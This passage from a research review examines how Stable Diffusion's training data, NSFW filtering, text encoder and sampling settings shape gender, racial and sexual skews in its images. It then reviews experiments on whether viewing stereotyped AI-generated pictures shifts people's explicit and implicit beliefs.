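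The results for race were inconclusive because too few captions combined the tested words with pictures of non-white people. The evidence that LAION explains the model's racial stereotypes therefore consists mostly of similarities between its images and the model's outputs. For example, people perceived as Middle Eastern are overrepresented in pictures with crime-related captions, and the prompt "a terrorist" produces brown men with beards. Nobody has shown how closely such patterns match across many words.

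### Removing sexual images before version 2

The best evidence that the training images cause the outputs comes from changing the training data. Stability AI did this for its own reasons when it filtered sexual images out of the training set for Stable Diffusion 2.

Stable Diffusion 1.4 closely associated some nationalities with nudity. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2023) used it to make 100 pictures for each of 50 countries, from prompts such as "japanese body". The wording was deliberately ambiguous, since a web search for such a phrase might return lightly dressed people in body comparisons, or a flag. Using a nudity detector, they found exposed genitals in more than 75% of the Japanese pictures, compared with an average of 35%. They then retrieved the 100 images in the English part of LAION that CLIP placed closest to each prompt. For Japan, 90% were explicit,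 compared with an average of 22%.

The same country therefore had the most nudity in both the training data and the output. The levels matched less well. For Japan, the model's images had less nudity than the nearest training images, but on average they had more. The comparison also used CLIP to select the images, so part of the match may reflect CLIP's associations.

For version 2.0, Stability AI filtered the training images with a LAION classifier that estimates how likely an image is to be sexual. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card* lists the cutoff as 0.1, far stricter than the 0.45 that LAION later chose for its own list. Emad Mostaque, then Stability AI's chief executive, defended the filter as a protection against child abuse imagery. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* quotes him as telling users, "You can't have children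 and NSFW content in an open model."

Many users were unhappy. Some accused the company of censorship, and a group called Unstable Diffusion planned to raise money for models without such restrictions. Others found it harder to get good pictures of people. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) confirms that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". For version 2.1, released two weeks after 2.0, the company trained the model further with the cutoff raised to 0.98, so that the filter removed only images the classifier was almost certain were sexual.

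The supplement to *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023) compares Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 2.0 on the country prompts and on I2P, the paper's own collection of prompts that invite unsafe content.

| Prompts | Inappropriate pictures, version 1.4 | Inappropriate pictures, version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| A country's name and "body" | 36% | 12% |
| Sexual I2P prompts | 35% | 29% |
| All I2P prompts | 39% | 40% |

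Nudity in images generated from the country prompts fell by two-thirds. The drop for sexual I2P prompts was much smaller, possibly because the researchers also used a second classifier there, which detects many kinds of unsafe content and often flags harmless pictures. Some of the images it flagged would not have contained nudity, so a filter for sexual images could not have removed them.

The last row is a rough control. If the new version had become less likely to draw objectionable pictures in general, its score across all the prompts should also have fallen, but it did not. The decline was specific to the kind of picture that Stability AI had removed, so the filter probably caused much of the drop in nudity, and the sexual training images had probably caused much of the nudity in version 1.

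Wu and colleagues also attribute the lower rate of unsafe pictures in version 2.1 to filtering. This result is harder to explain by the filter alone, because Stability AI had loosened it by then, though only for the final stage of training. The first version of 2.1 started from the finished 2.0 model, which had been trained for 1.4 million steps under the strict filter, and was trained for 220,000 more.

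The pattern across nationalities also differed in version 2.1. Ghosh and Caliskan found that its pictures of Japanese women were among the least sexualised and those of Venezuelan and Colombian women were the most. The filter may have removed many of the images that linked "Japanese" with nudity, but the two tests also used quite different prompts. Asking for a "body" is much more likely to produce nudity than asking for a front-facing photo.

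### Side effects of the filter

Filtering sexual images could also have made Stable Diffusion's gender skew worse, as it did for DALL-E 2. Luccioni and colleagues found fewer women in version 2's pictures than in version 1.4's, but Gupta and Brown found almost no difference between 1.5 and 2.1. The filter could plausibly have removed disproportionately many images of women from the training data, but these results are too inconsistent to show that it did.

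They also can't isolate the filter's effect, because Stability AI changed several other things in the same release. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*, the new model was trained from scratch, had a different text encoder, used a new selection of "aesthetic" images and could make larger pictures. Wu and colleagues note that the denoising network stayed about the same size, with roughly 860 million weights, so a larger network isn't the explanation.

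Comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with 2.1 would be a cleaner test of the filter, since both use the same encoder and 2.1 is a further-trained copy of 2.0, though the extra training could have effects of its own. Most of the comparisons above are instead between a version of Stable Diffusion 1 and a version of Stable Diffusion 2.

### What the text encoder contributes

The change of text encoder also had visible effects. In version 1, people often added "in the style of Greg Rutkowski", a fantasy artist, to their prompts to get an attractive picture. Willison (2022) noted on his blog, in *29th November 2022*, that this no longer worked in version 2. Users suspected that Stability AI had removed Rutkowski's work from the training images.

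Mostaque denied this and said the encoder was responsible. By his account, OpenAI had trained CLIP, the encoder in version 1, on an unpublished set of pictures that included many artists and celebrities, while LAION's set did not. The new encoder, OpenCLIP, was trained on LAION's data, so it gave the denoising network less information about those names.

If he was right, version 1's outputs partly reflected pictures outside LAION. His explanation also suited the company. *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint* (Meyer, 2022) reports that Mostaque was less willing to discuss whether the changes to artists and celebrities were meant to avoid lawsuits. But the explanation is technically reasonable, and it fits with users having to learn new ways of writing prompts in general.

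CLIP could have passed on stereotypes in the same way, even for jobs where LAION's pictures were more mixed. Seshadri and colleagues list this as a limitation, since they compared the output only with LAION and could not estimate CLIP's contribution.

For the same reason, the small amplification they found does not show that LAION alone explains the output. CLIP's training images and LAION's both came largely from the web and may have had similar skews. If so, the output would match LAION whichever of the two had more influence. A proper test would train the same denoising network twice on the same images, once with each encoder, and compare the people in the resulting images.

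### Sampling settings

A model's skew can also change while its training data and weights stay the same. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer" and varied only the number of denoising steps, from 6 to 250. Another AI model judged whether each lawyer was a man. The share judged to be men rose with the number of steps, from 94.9% to 98.7%.

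The share of women fell from 5.1% to 1.3%, about a quarter of what it had been. The drop is too large to be chance, since the researchers used at least 650 pictures for each setting. Picture quality stopped improving well before the skew stopped growing. Roos and colleagues suggest that using few steps introduces numerical errors early on, which push some pictures away from the most typical result, and that later steps repair the picture without making it typical again.

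People seldom use 6 steps or 250, so the effect within the normal range of about 30 to 50 is probably smaller. The effect is also modest compared with that of the prompt's wording. Seshadri and colleagues found that "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men in version 1.4, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women.

The guidance scale, which exaggerates the prompt's influence, could matter more. In an idealised version of guidance, a group's share of the output is proportional to

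p(group) × [p(group | word) / p(group)]^g

where p(group) is the group's share of all the people in the data, p(group | word) is its share of the people pictured with that word, and g is the guidance scale. Suppose that men make up 50% of all people and 60% of engineers. At g = 1 the model would draw 60% men. At the usual setting of 7.5, men's share would be

1.2^7.5 / (1.2^7.5 + 0.8^7.5) ≈ 95%

A slight majority in the training data would become a near-total majority in the output. Real models don't follow this formula exactly, because the program applies guidance to noisy, unfinished pictures at every step. The formula probably overstates the effect, since the 35-point increase in this example is far larger than the average amplification of 4 to 13 points that Seshadri and colleagues measured.

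Roos and colleagues found the predicted pattern in small models they trained themselves. They trained one on photographs in which nearly all the young people were women and nearly all the old people were men. The faces it generated departed from this link between age and gender more often than the training photographs did at low guidance, and less often at high guidance. The results were similar for handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, where each digit usually had its own colour. Because they knew exactly what was in the training images, this is much clearer evidence of amplification than any comparison with LAION. They did not report the same test for Stable Diffusion, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

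*Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) supports the same idea with tests of models that used no guidance. The researchers trained diffusion models on two labelled collections, one of celebrity faces and one of clothes. The models also had no prompts or text encoder, and learned only to make more pictures like those in the collection. For clear-cut features of the faces, such as eyeglasses or being labelled male, the share in the output differed from the share in the data by about 0.7 percentage points on average. For features that are a matter of degree, such as looking young or smiling, the average difference was at least 3.3 points.

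Zhang and colleagues trace the larger differences partly to the classifier that labelled the pictures. Many faces are close to its boundary between "young" and "not young", so a slight change in the pictures switches many labels, while few faces are close to the boundary for wearing glasses. The denoising process therefore seems to add little gender skew. If Stable Diffusion amplifies the skew in its training data, the prompt, the encoder and guidance are more likely reasons, although the celebrity portraits in this test are a far simpler dataset than LAION.

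### Training on different pictures

The most direct test would be to train Stable Diffusion twice, once on the original data and once on a rebalanced copy, with everything else the same. No one appears to have published such a test. One obstacle is computing time. According to the model card, training took 200,000 hours on A100 chips, which are used in data centres, and would take about 23 years on a single chip. Until recently, there were also no labels for the people in LAION's pictures. Girrbach and colleagues have published a way to produce them for LAION-400M, and they recommend experiments with rebalanced data, especially to study race.

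Researchers have instead trained the finished model further on a much smaller set of pictures. *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (2026) lists six methods that rely on extra training or similar changes, and says they are often costly and need access to the model's weights or data. The need for access makes them hard to use on closed services such as Midjourney.

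*Mitigating stereotypical biases in text to image generative systems* (2023) reports the most informative of these experiments about cause, because it also varied the captions. Researchers trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 further on 89,000 pictures chosen to counter its usual skews, once with captions that stated each person's gender and ethnicity and once with captions that did not. They then measured the ratio of women to men in the output, where 1 means equal numbers.

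| Model | Women per man | Share of women |
|---|---|---|
| Original version 1.5 | 0.45 | 31% |
| Further training, captions state gender and ethnicity | 0.89 | 47% |
| Further training, captions don't state them | 1.57 | 61% |

The same pictures had a stronger effect when the captions left gender out. This fits the argument that a model learns its default for "engineer" mainly from captions that say only "engineer". But the pictures also raised the share of women by 16 points when the captions stated gender, so the model does not treat "female engineer" and "engineer" as entirely separate. Adding pictures of women labelled by gender may therefore help users who write vague prompts, though less than adding unlabelled ones. The pattern was reversed for skin tone. People with dark skin made up 32% of the output when the captions stated ethnicity and 18% when they didn't.

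Much smaller sets of pictures can also change the outputs. In *Training Unbiased Diffusion Models From Biased Dataset* (2024), the original model produced only women for the prompt "nurse", but after further training with about 50 reference pictures, it produced a male nurse. The paper shows examples but doesn't report how often men appeared after the further training.

*AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024) reports a more even result with a method called ITI-GEN, which the researchers trained on 50 pictures per gender and 25 per race. They generated 100 pictures for each of the 12 combinations of gender and race, so the balance was largely set in advance. The output for "a photo of a person" was evenly divided by gender and nearly so by race, except that the classifier confused Latino faces with white and Middle Eastern ones. The test shows that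 the method can produce each group on request, but it doesn't show that the model's default had changed.

These experiments show that further training on new images can change the kinds of people Stable Diffusion draws by default. They don't prove that LAION's images caused the original default, because further training could also override a skew that came from CLIP.

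## Experiments on people who see the images

Researchers have tested whether stereotyped pictures affect viewers by showing people generated pictures and then measuring their beliefs about a job or a group. Most of these experiments found a small shift in beliefs immediately afterwards, but one set of experiments with 1,881 participants found that stereotyped pictures did not strengthen people's automatic associations. None of the experiments tested sexual pictures.

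### Picking the likeliest financial manager

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) recruited 100 people online for a three-stage experiment.

1. Participants saw photographs of six people at a time: a white, an Asian and a Black man, and a white, an Asian and a Black woman. They clicked on the one most likely to be a financial manager, and did this 100 times. The researchers had matched the faces for age and attractiveness.
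2. Half of the participants then saw 100 screens, each with three pictures of financial managers from Stable Diffusion 2.1, for 1.5 seconds per screen. White men made up 85% of these pictures. The other half, the control group, saw fractals, which are abstract patterns.
3. Everyone repeated the first stage.

| Person chosen | Before generated managers | After | Before fractals | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
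| White man | 32.4% | 38.2% | 28.4% | 27.3% |
| White woman | 14.9% | 14.4% | 15.6% | 15.4% |
| Asian man | 14.7% | 14.6% | 12.0% | 11.2% |
| Asian woman | 20.2% | 17.1% | 20.5% | 19.7% |
| Black man | 6.6% | 5.6% | 8.8% | 9.3% |
| Black woman | 11.1% | 10.1% | 14.6% | 17.1% |

People who saw the generated pictures chose white men 5.8 percentage points more often afterwards, while those who saw the fractals chose them 1.1 points less often. The difference between the groups is about 7 points, with a margin of error from 1 to 13. A drop in choices of Asian women accounted for more than half of the increase. The shift seems to have made the answers less accurate, at least for the United States, where men are 44.3% of financial managers and white women are probably the largest group.

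The control group shows that repeating the task does not produce this shift by itself. But the shift could have come from seeing any pictures of financial managers, rather than from the skew in them, because the control group saw only fractals. A third group who saw an equal mix of managers would have separated these two effects. Participants may also have guessed the study's purpose, since they answered the same question before and after seeing what the researchers had described as AI-made pictures of financial managers. Some may have treated the pictures as a hint about the expected answer.

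The sample is also small. With 50 people per group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least 0.56 standard deviations, and Glickman and Sharot found one of 0.46. Experiments this small tend to overestimate the effects they detect. The pair report the same result from a follow-up with a slightly different task, which makes a fluke less likely, but no other team appears to have repeated the experiment. Glickman and Sharot tested people only in the same session and say that further research must establish how long the effect lasts.

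### Adding balanced pictures

The four studies in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* compared skewed pictures with balanced ones. AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki, who registered their plans in advance, showed each participant six pictures, asked questions about each, and then asked for the participant's view of the group as a whole. In one study, participants described the age, skin tone and head covering of six Middle Eastern women, then estimated what percentage of Middle Eastern women cover their heads. Some participants saw pictures from the standard Stable Diffusion XL, in which all the women had their heads covered, while others saw pictures from a fine-tuned variant, in which half had their hair showing. The other three studies dealt with race in occupations, gender in occupations and the appearance of Middle Eastern men. For each of the four questions,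 another 135 people answered without seeing any pictures.

In all four studies, people who saw the balanced set gave less stereotyped answers than those who saw no pictures. People who saw the skewed set gave more stereotyped answers than the no-picture group in three studies, and the fourth found no significant effect. The paper presents the sizes of these effects only in charts.

AlDahoul and colleagues describe the changes as increases or decreases in "bias", but a less stereotyped answer isn't always more accurate. A lower estimate for head coverings is an improvement only if the people who saw no pictures had guessed too high. The true share varies widely between countries, and the researchers did not show that half is the right figure for the region.

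The procedure probably made the effects larger than they would be in ordinary viewing. Describing six head coverings in a row draws attention to head coverings. When asked for a percentage a minute later, a person who knows little about the subject may reasonably use the six pictures as evidence. The experiment shows that people use generated pictures to answer a question, but it is weaker evidence that the pictures change firmly held beliefs.

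### A null result for implicit bias

People can also adjust their answers to suit the experimenter, but this is harder on a test of reaction time. Sim, Brigham and colleagues used a reaction-time test in three studies (*Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans' Implicit Bias*, 2025). They told participants that the task was to evaluate a new image generator. Participants chose prompts from a list, saw four pictures for each, and rated how many looked like real photographs. All the pictures came from Stable Diffusion XL, and the researchers controlled how many showed women.

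The prompts included six occupations stereotyped as men's, such as physicist, and six stereotyped as women's, such as nurse. Participants in the main groups saw four pictures for each occupation. Depending on the group, all four fitted the stereotype, most did, two showed women and two showed men, or all four contradicted it. A comparison group saw only pictures of objects, such as books and DVDs.

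Everyone then took an implicit association test, in which people sort words into categories as fast as they can. If somebody associates brilliance with men, they should be faster when words for men and words such as "genius" share a key than when words for women and "genius" do. The usual score is

D = (average time with the unexpected pairing − average time with the expected pairing) / standard deviation of the times

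A score of 0 means no difference in speed. Participants who had seen only objects showed a fairly strong association between men and brilliance. Stereotyped pictures did not increase this association, and evenly split pictures did not reduce it, but pictures that all contradicted the stereotype did reduce it. The paper's abstract reports this reduction for the first two studies but not for the third, although Sim and colleagues designed the third partly to replicate it.

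The null result for stereotyped pictures deserves as much weight as the positive findings about explicit answers. It comes from a larger sample, and from pictures close to what Stable Diffusion XL produces when no gender is requested. More than 75% of the model's occupation pictures fitted the stereotype. But the null result does not prove that there was no effect. If the 1,881 participants were spread evenly over the 11 groups in the three studies, each group had about 170 people. That is enough to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations 80% of the time, but the studies could easily have missed a smaller one.

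The pictures also showed who does a job, while the test measured how quickly viewers pair "man" with "genius". A viewer could come to believe that more physicists are men without making that pairing any faster. This null result therefore doesn't contradict the shift in choices of financial managers.

In both experiments that included pictures against the stereotype, those pictures had a more consistent effect than pictures that matched it. One likely reason is that a person who already expects a physicist to be a man learns little from seeing four more male physicists, but may notice four women. If so, Stable Diffusion's usual output may preserve existing stereotypes more than it strengthens them. Sim and colleagues similarly suggest that brief exposure may not be enough to change a bias that is already strong.

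### Generated pictures and ordinary ones

Online pictures were skewed before image generators existed, so it matters whether generated pictures affect people differently. In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of ordinary search results on a nationally representative American sample, of whom 423 people completed the task. One group searched Google Images for 22 occupations and uploaded a picture of each. Another found a written description of each in Google News, and a control group searched for unrelated things, such as apples and guitars. After each search, participants rated which gender they most associated with an occupation, from −1 (female) to 1 (male).

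Ratings in the picture group were on average 0.06 (3% of the scale's length) further from zero than those in the other two groups. The text group did not differ significantly from the control group. The difference was much larger for some occupations. For example, the average rating for "model" was −0.32 after reading and −0.62 after looking at pictures. An earlier experiment by the same team, with nearly the same design but no control group, gave consistent results.

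Nobody appears to have compared the effects of generated pictures and photographs directly, by showing each to a different group with the same mix of people in both sets, but a rough comparison is possible. The pictures that people uploaded were more gendered than the texts by 0.42 on average, and the ratings moved by 0.06, or 14% of that difference. In the experiment on financial managers, white men received 32% of the choices at first and made up 85% of the generated pictures. The net shift of 7 points was 13% of that gap. The two measures differ too much for the similarity of these percentages to mean anything, but the figures give no sign that generated pictures are more persuasive than ordinary ones.

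People who know that AI made a picture might dismiss it as artificial, or they might trust it more, since people consider AI fairly objective, as Messingschlager and Appel (2026) point out in *Algorithmic bias in image-generating artificial intelligence*. AlDahoul and colleagues tested whether this knowledge matters by telling some participants that an artist had made the pictures, and found that it made no significant difference to the pictures' effect.

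Labels did matter in another experiment by Glickman and Sharot, in which people judged whether a group of faces looked more sad or more happy and then saw an AI system's answer. The system's answer was "more sad" too often. By the last round, people who knew the answers came from AI chose "more sad" 61% of the time, compared with 55% among people who believed the same answers came from another person. The origin of a picture of a manager may have mattered less because a picture makes no explicit claim, so people have less reason to consider how reliable its source is.

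The results for implicit bias conflict. Guilbeault and colleagues found that the picture group associated men with science and women with the liberal arts more strongly than the control group did (a difference of 0.11 in the D score), while Sim and colleagues found no increase in implicit bias from stereotyped pictures. The two experiments used different tests, which could explain the conflict. Many of the occupations in the Google experiment belonged to science or the arts, so they matched its test more closely. Guilbeault and colleagues call their implicit results only suggestive. The picture group's score was not significantly higher than the text group's, and the implicit scores were less stable across their studies than the explicit ratings.

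### What people choose and how they react

Users of an image generator also select pictures, and other people see the ones they select. *Stereotypes in Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content* (Gao, Xia and Zhong, 2025) examined this selection in five experiments on 2,994 American adults. Participants were more likely to pick a stereotyped picture when the set contained more of them. This is partly due to chance, since a person who picks at random from pictures of three men and one woman will choose a man 75% of the time. Participants' existing biases also contributed. Making participants aware of the stereotypes could lead them to avoid pictures with stereotypes they considered harmful, but it did not stop them from choosing pictures with stereotypes they considered harmless.

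Many users may not want the kind of picture that reduced implicit bias. In the last study by Sim and colleagues, fewer than 5% of participants preferred pictures that reverse the usual genders. Most wanted pictures that match the real shares of women and men or are more evenly split. Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026), in *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*, also found a preference for realistic proportions.

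There is much less evidence about how Midjourney's pictures affect viewers. Grimmer, Khorikian-Ghazari and colleagues (2026), in *Psyche and pixels*, asked 239 people in Germany to rate pictures from Midjourney V6, DALL-E 3 or Microsoft's Designer, without revealing the prompts. Half of the eight Midjourney pictures showed psychiatric subjects, such as a psychiatric ward, and half showed other medical subjects, such as a hospital ward. People rated Midjourney's psychiatric pictures as more threatening, scary and run-down than its other medical pictures, and more often felt anger and disgust when they saw them. People also rated DALL-E 3's psychiatric pictures as more threatening and scary, but not significantly more run-down, and were slightly more often frightened by them.

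The researchers measured reactions to particular pictures and chose not to measure attitudes to people with mental illness. They used one randomly selected picture per prompt, so one grim picture of a ward could affect the result considerably. They also did not compare the pictures with real photographs, and a photograph of electroconvulsive therapy might frighten people too. About 89% of participants worked in health care, so the general public might react differently.

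### Minutes in a study and years of viewing

The participants who saw the images of financial managers looked at them for 150 seconds in total. Participants in the studies of faces saw six pictures, and those who tried the supposed new image generator saw at most 48 pictures of people. Ordinary viewers may see thousands of generated images over several years, but mixed with photographs, films and people they meet.

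Repetition could make the effect larger. In another experiment, Glickman and Sharot had people estimate what percentage of moving dots were going right, and then showed them an algorithm's estimates, which were 25 points too high on average. Although participants could see the dots for themselves, their own estimates rose by about 5 points over five rounds, and the error grew by about a point per round. In the main version of this task, people also underestimated how much the biased algorithm had influenced them. But the dots were new to everyone, whereas adults have had decades to form a view of who becomes a manager. Similar pictures helped to form that view, so seeing more of them may change it little.

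Sim and colleagues found that frequent users of image generators expressed more sexism and more explicit gender bias than less frequent users. The effect may build up over time, or people with such views may be more likely to use these tools. Only an experiment that varied what people saw over months could separate the two explanations.

Even a brief effect could matter if, for example, it occurs just before a recruiter reads applications. Sim and colleagues cite an experiment by Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) in which people who had seen stereotyped image search results for an occupation favoured men more in hiring decisions. The same test would be easy to run with generated images.

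Guilbeault and colleagues repeated their implicit test after three days, the longest delay in any of these experiments. The people who had searched for pictures still had a stronger bias than the control group, but those who had searched Google News did not.
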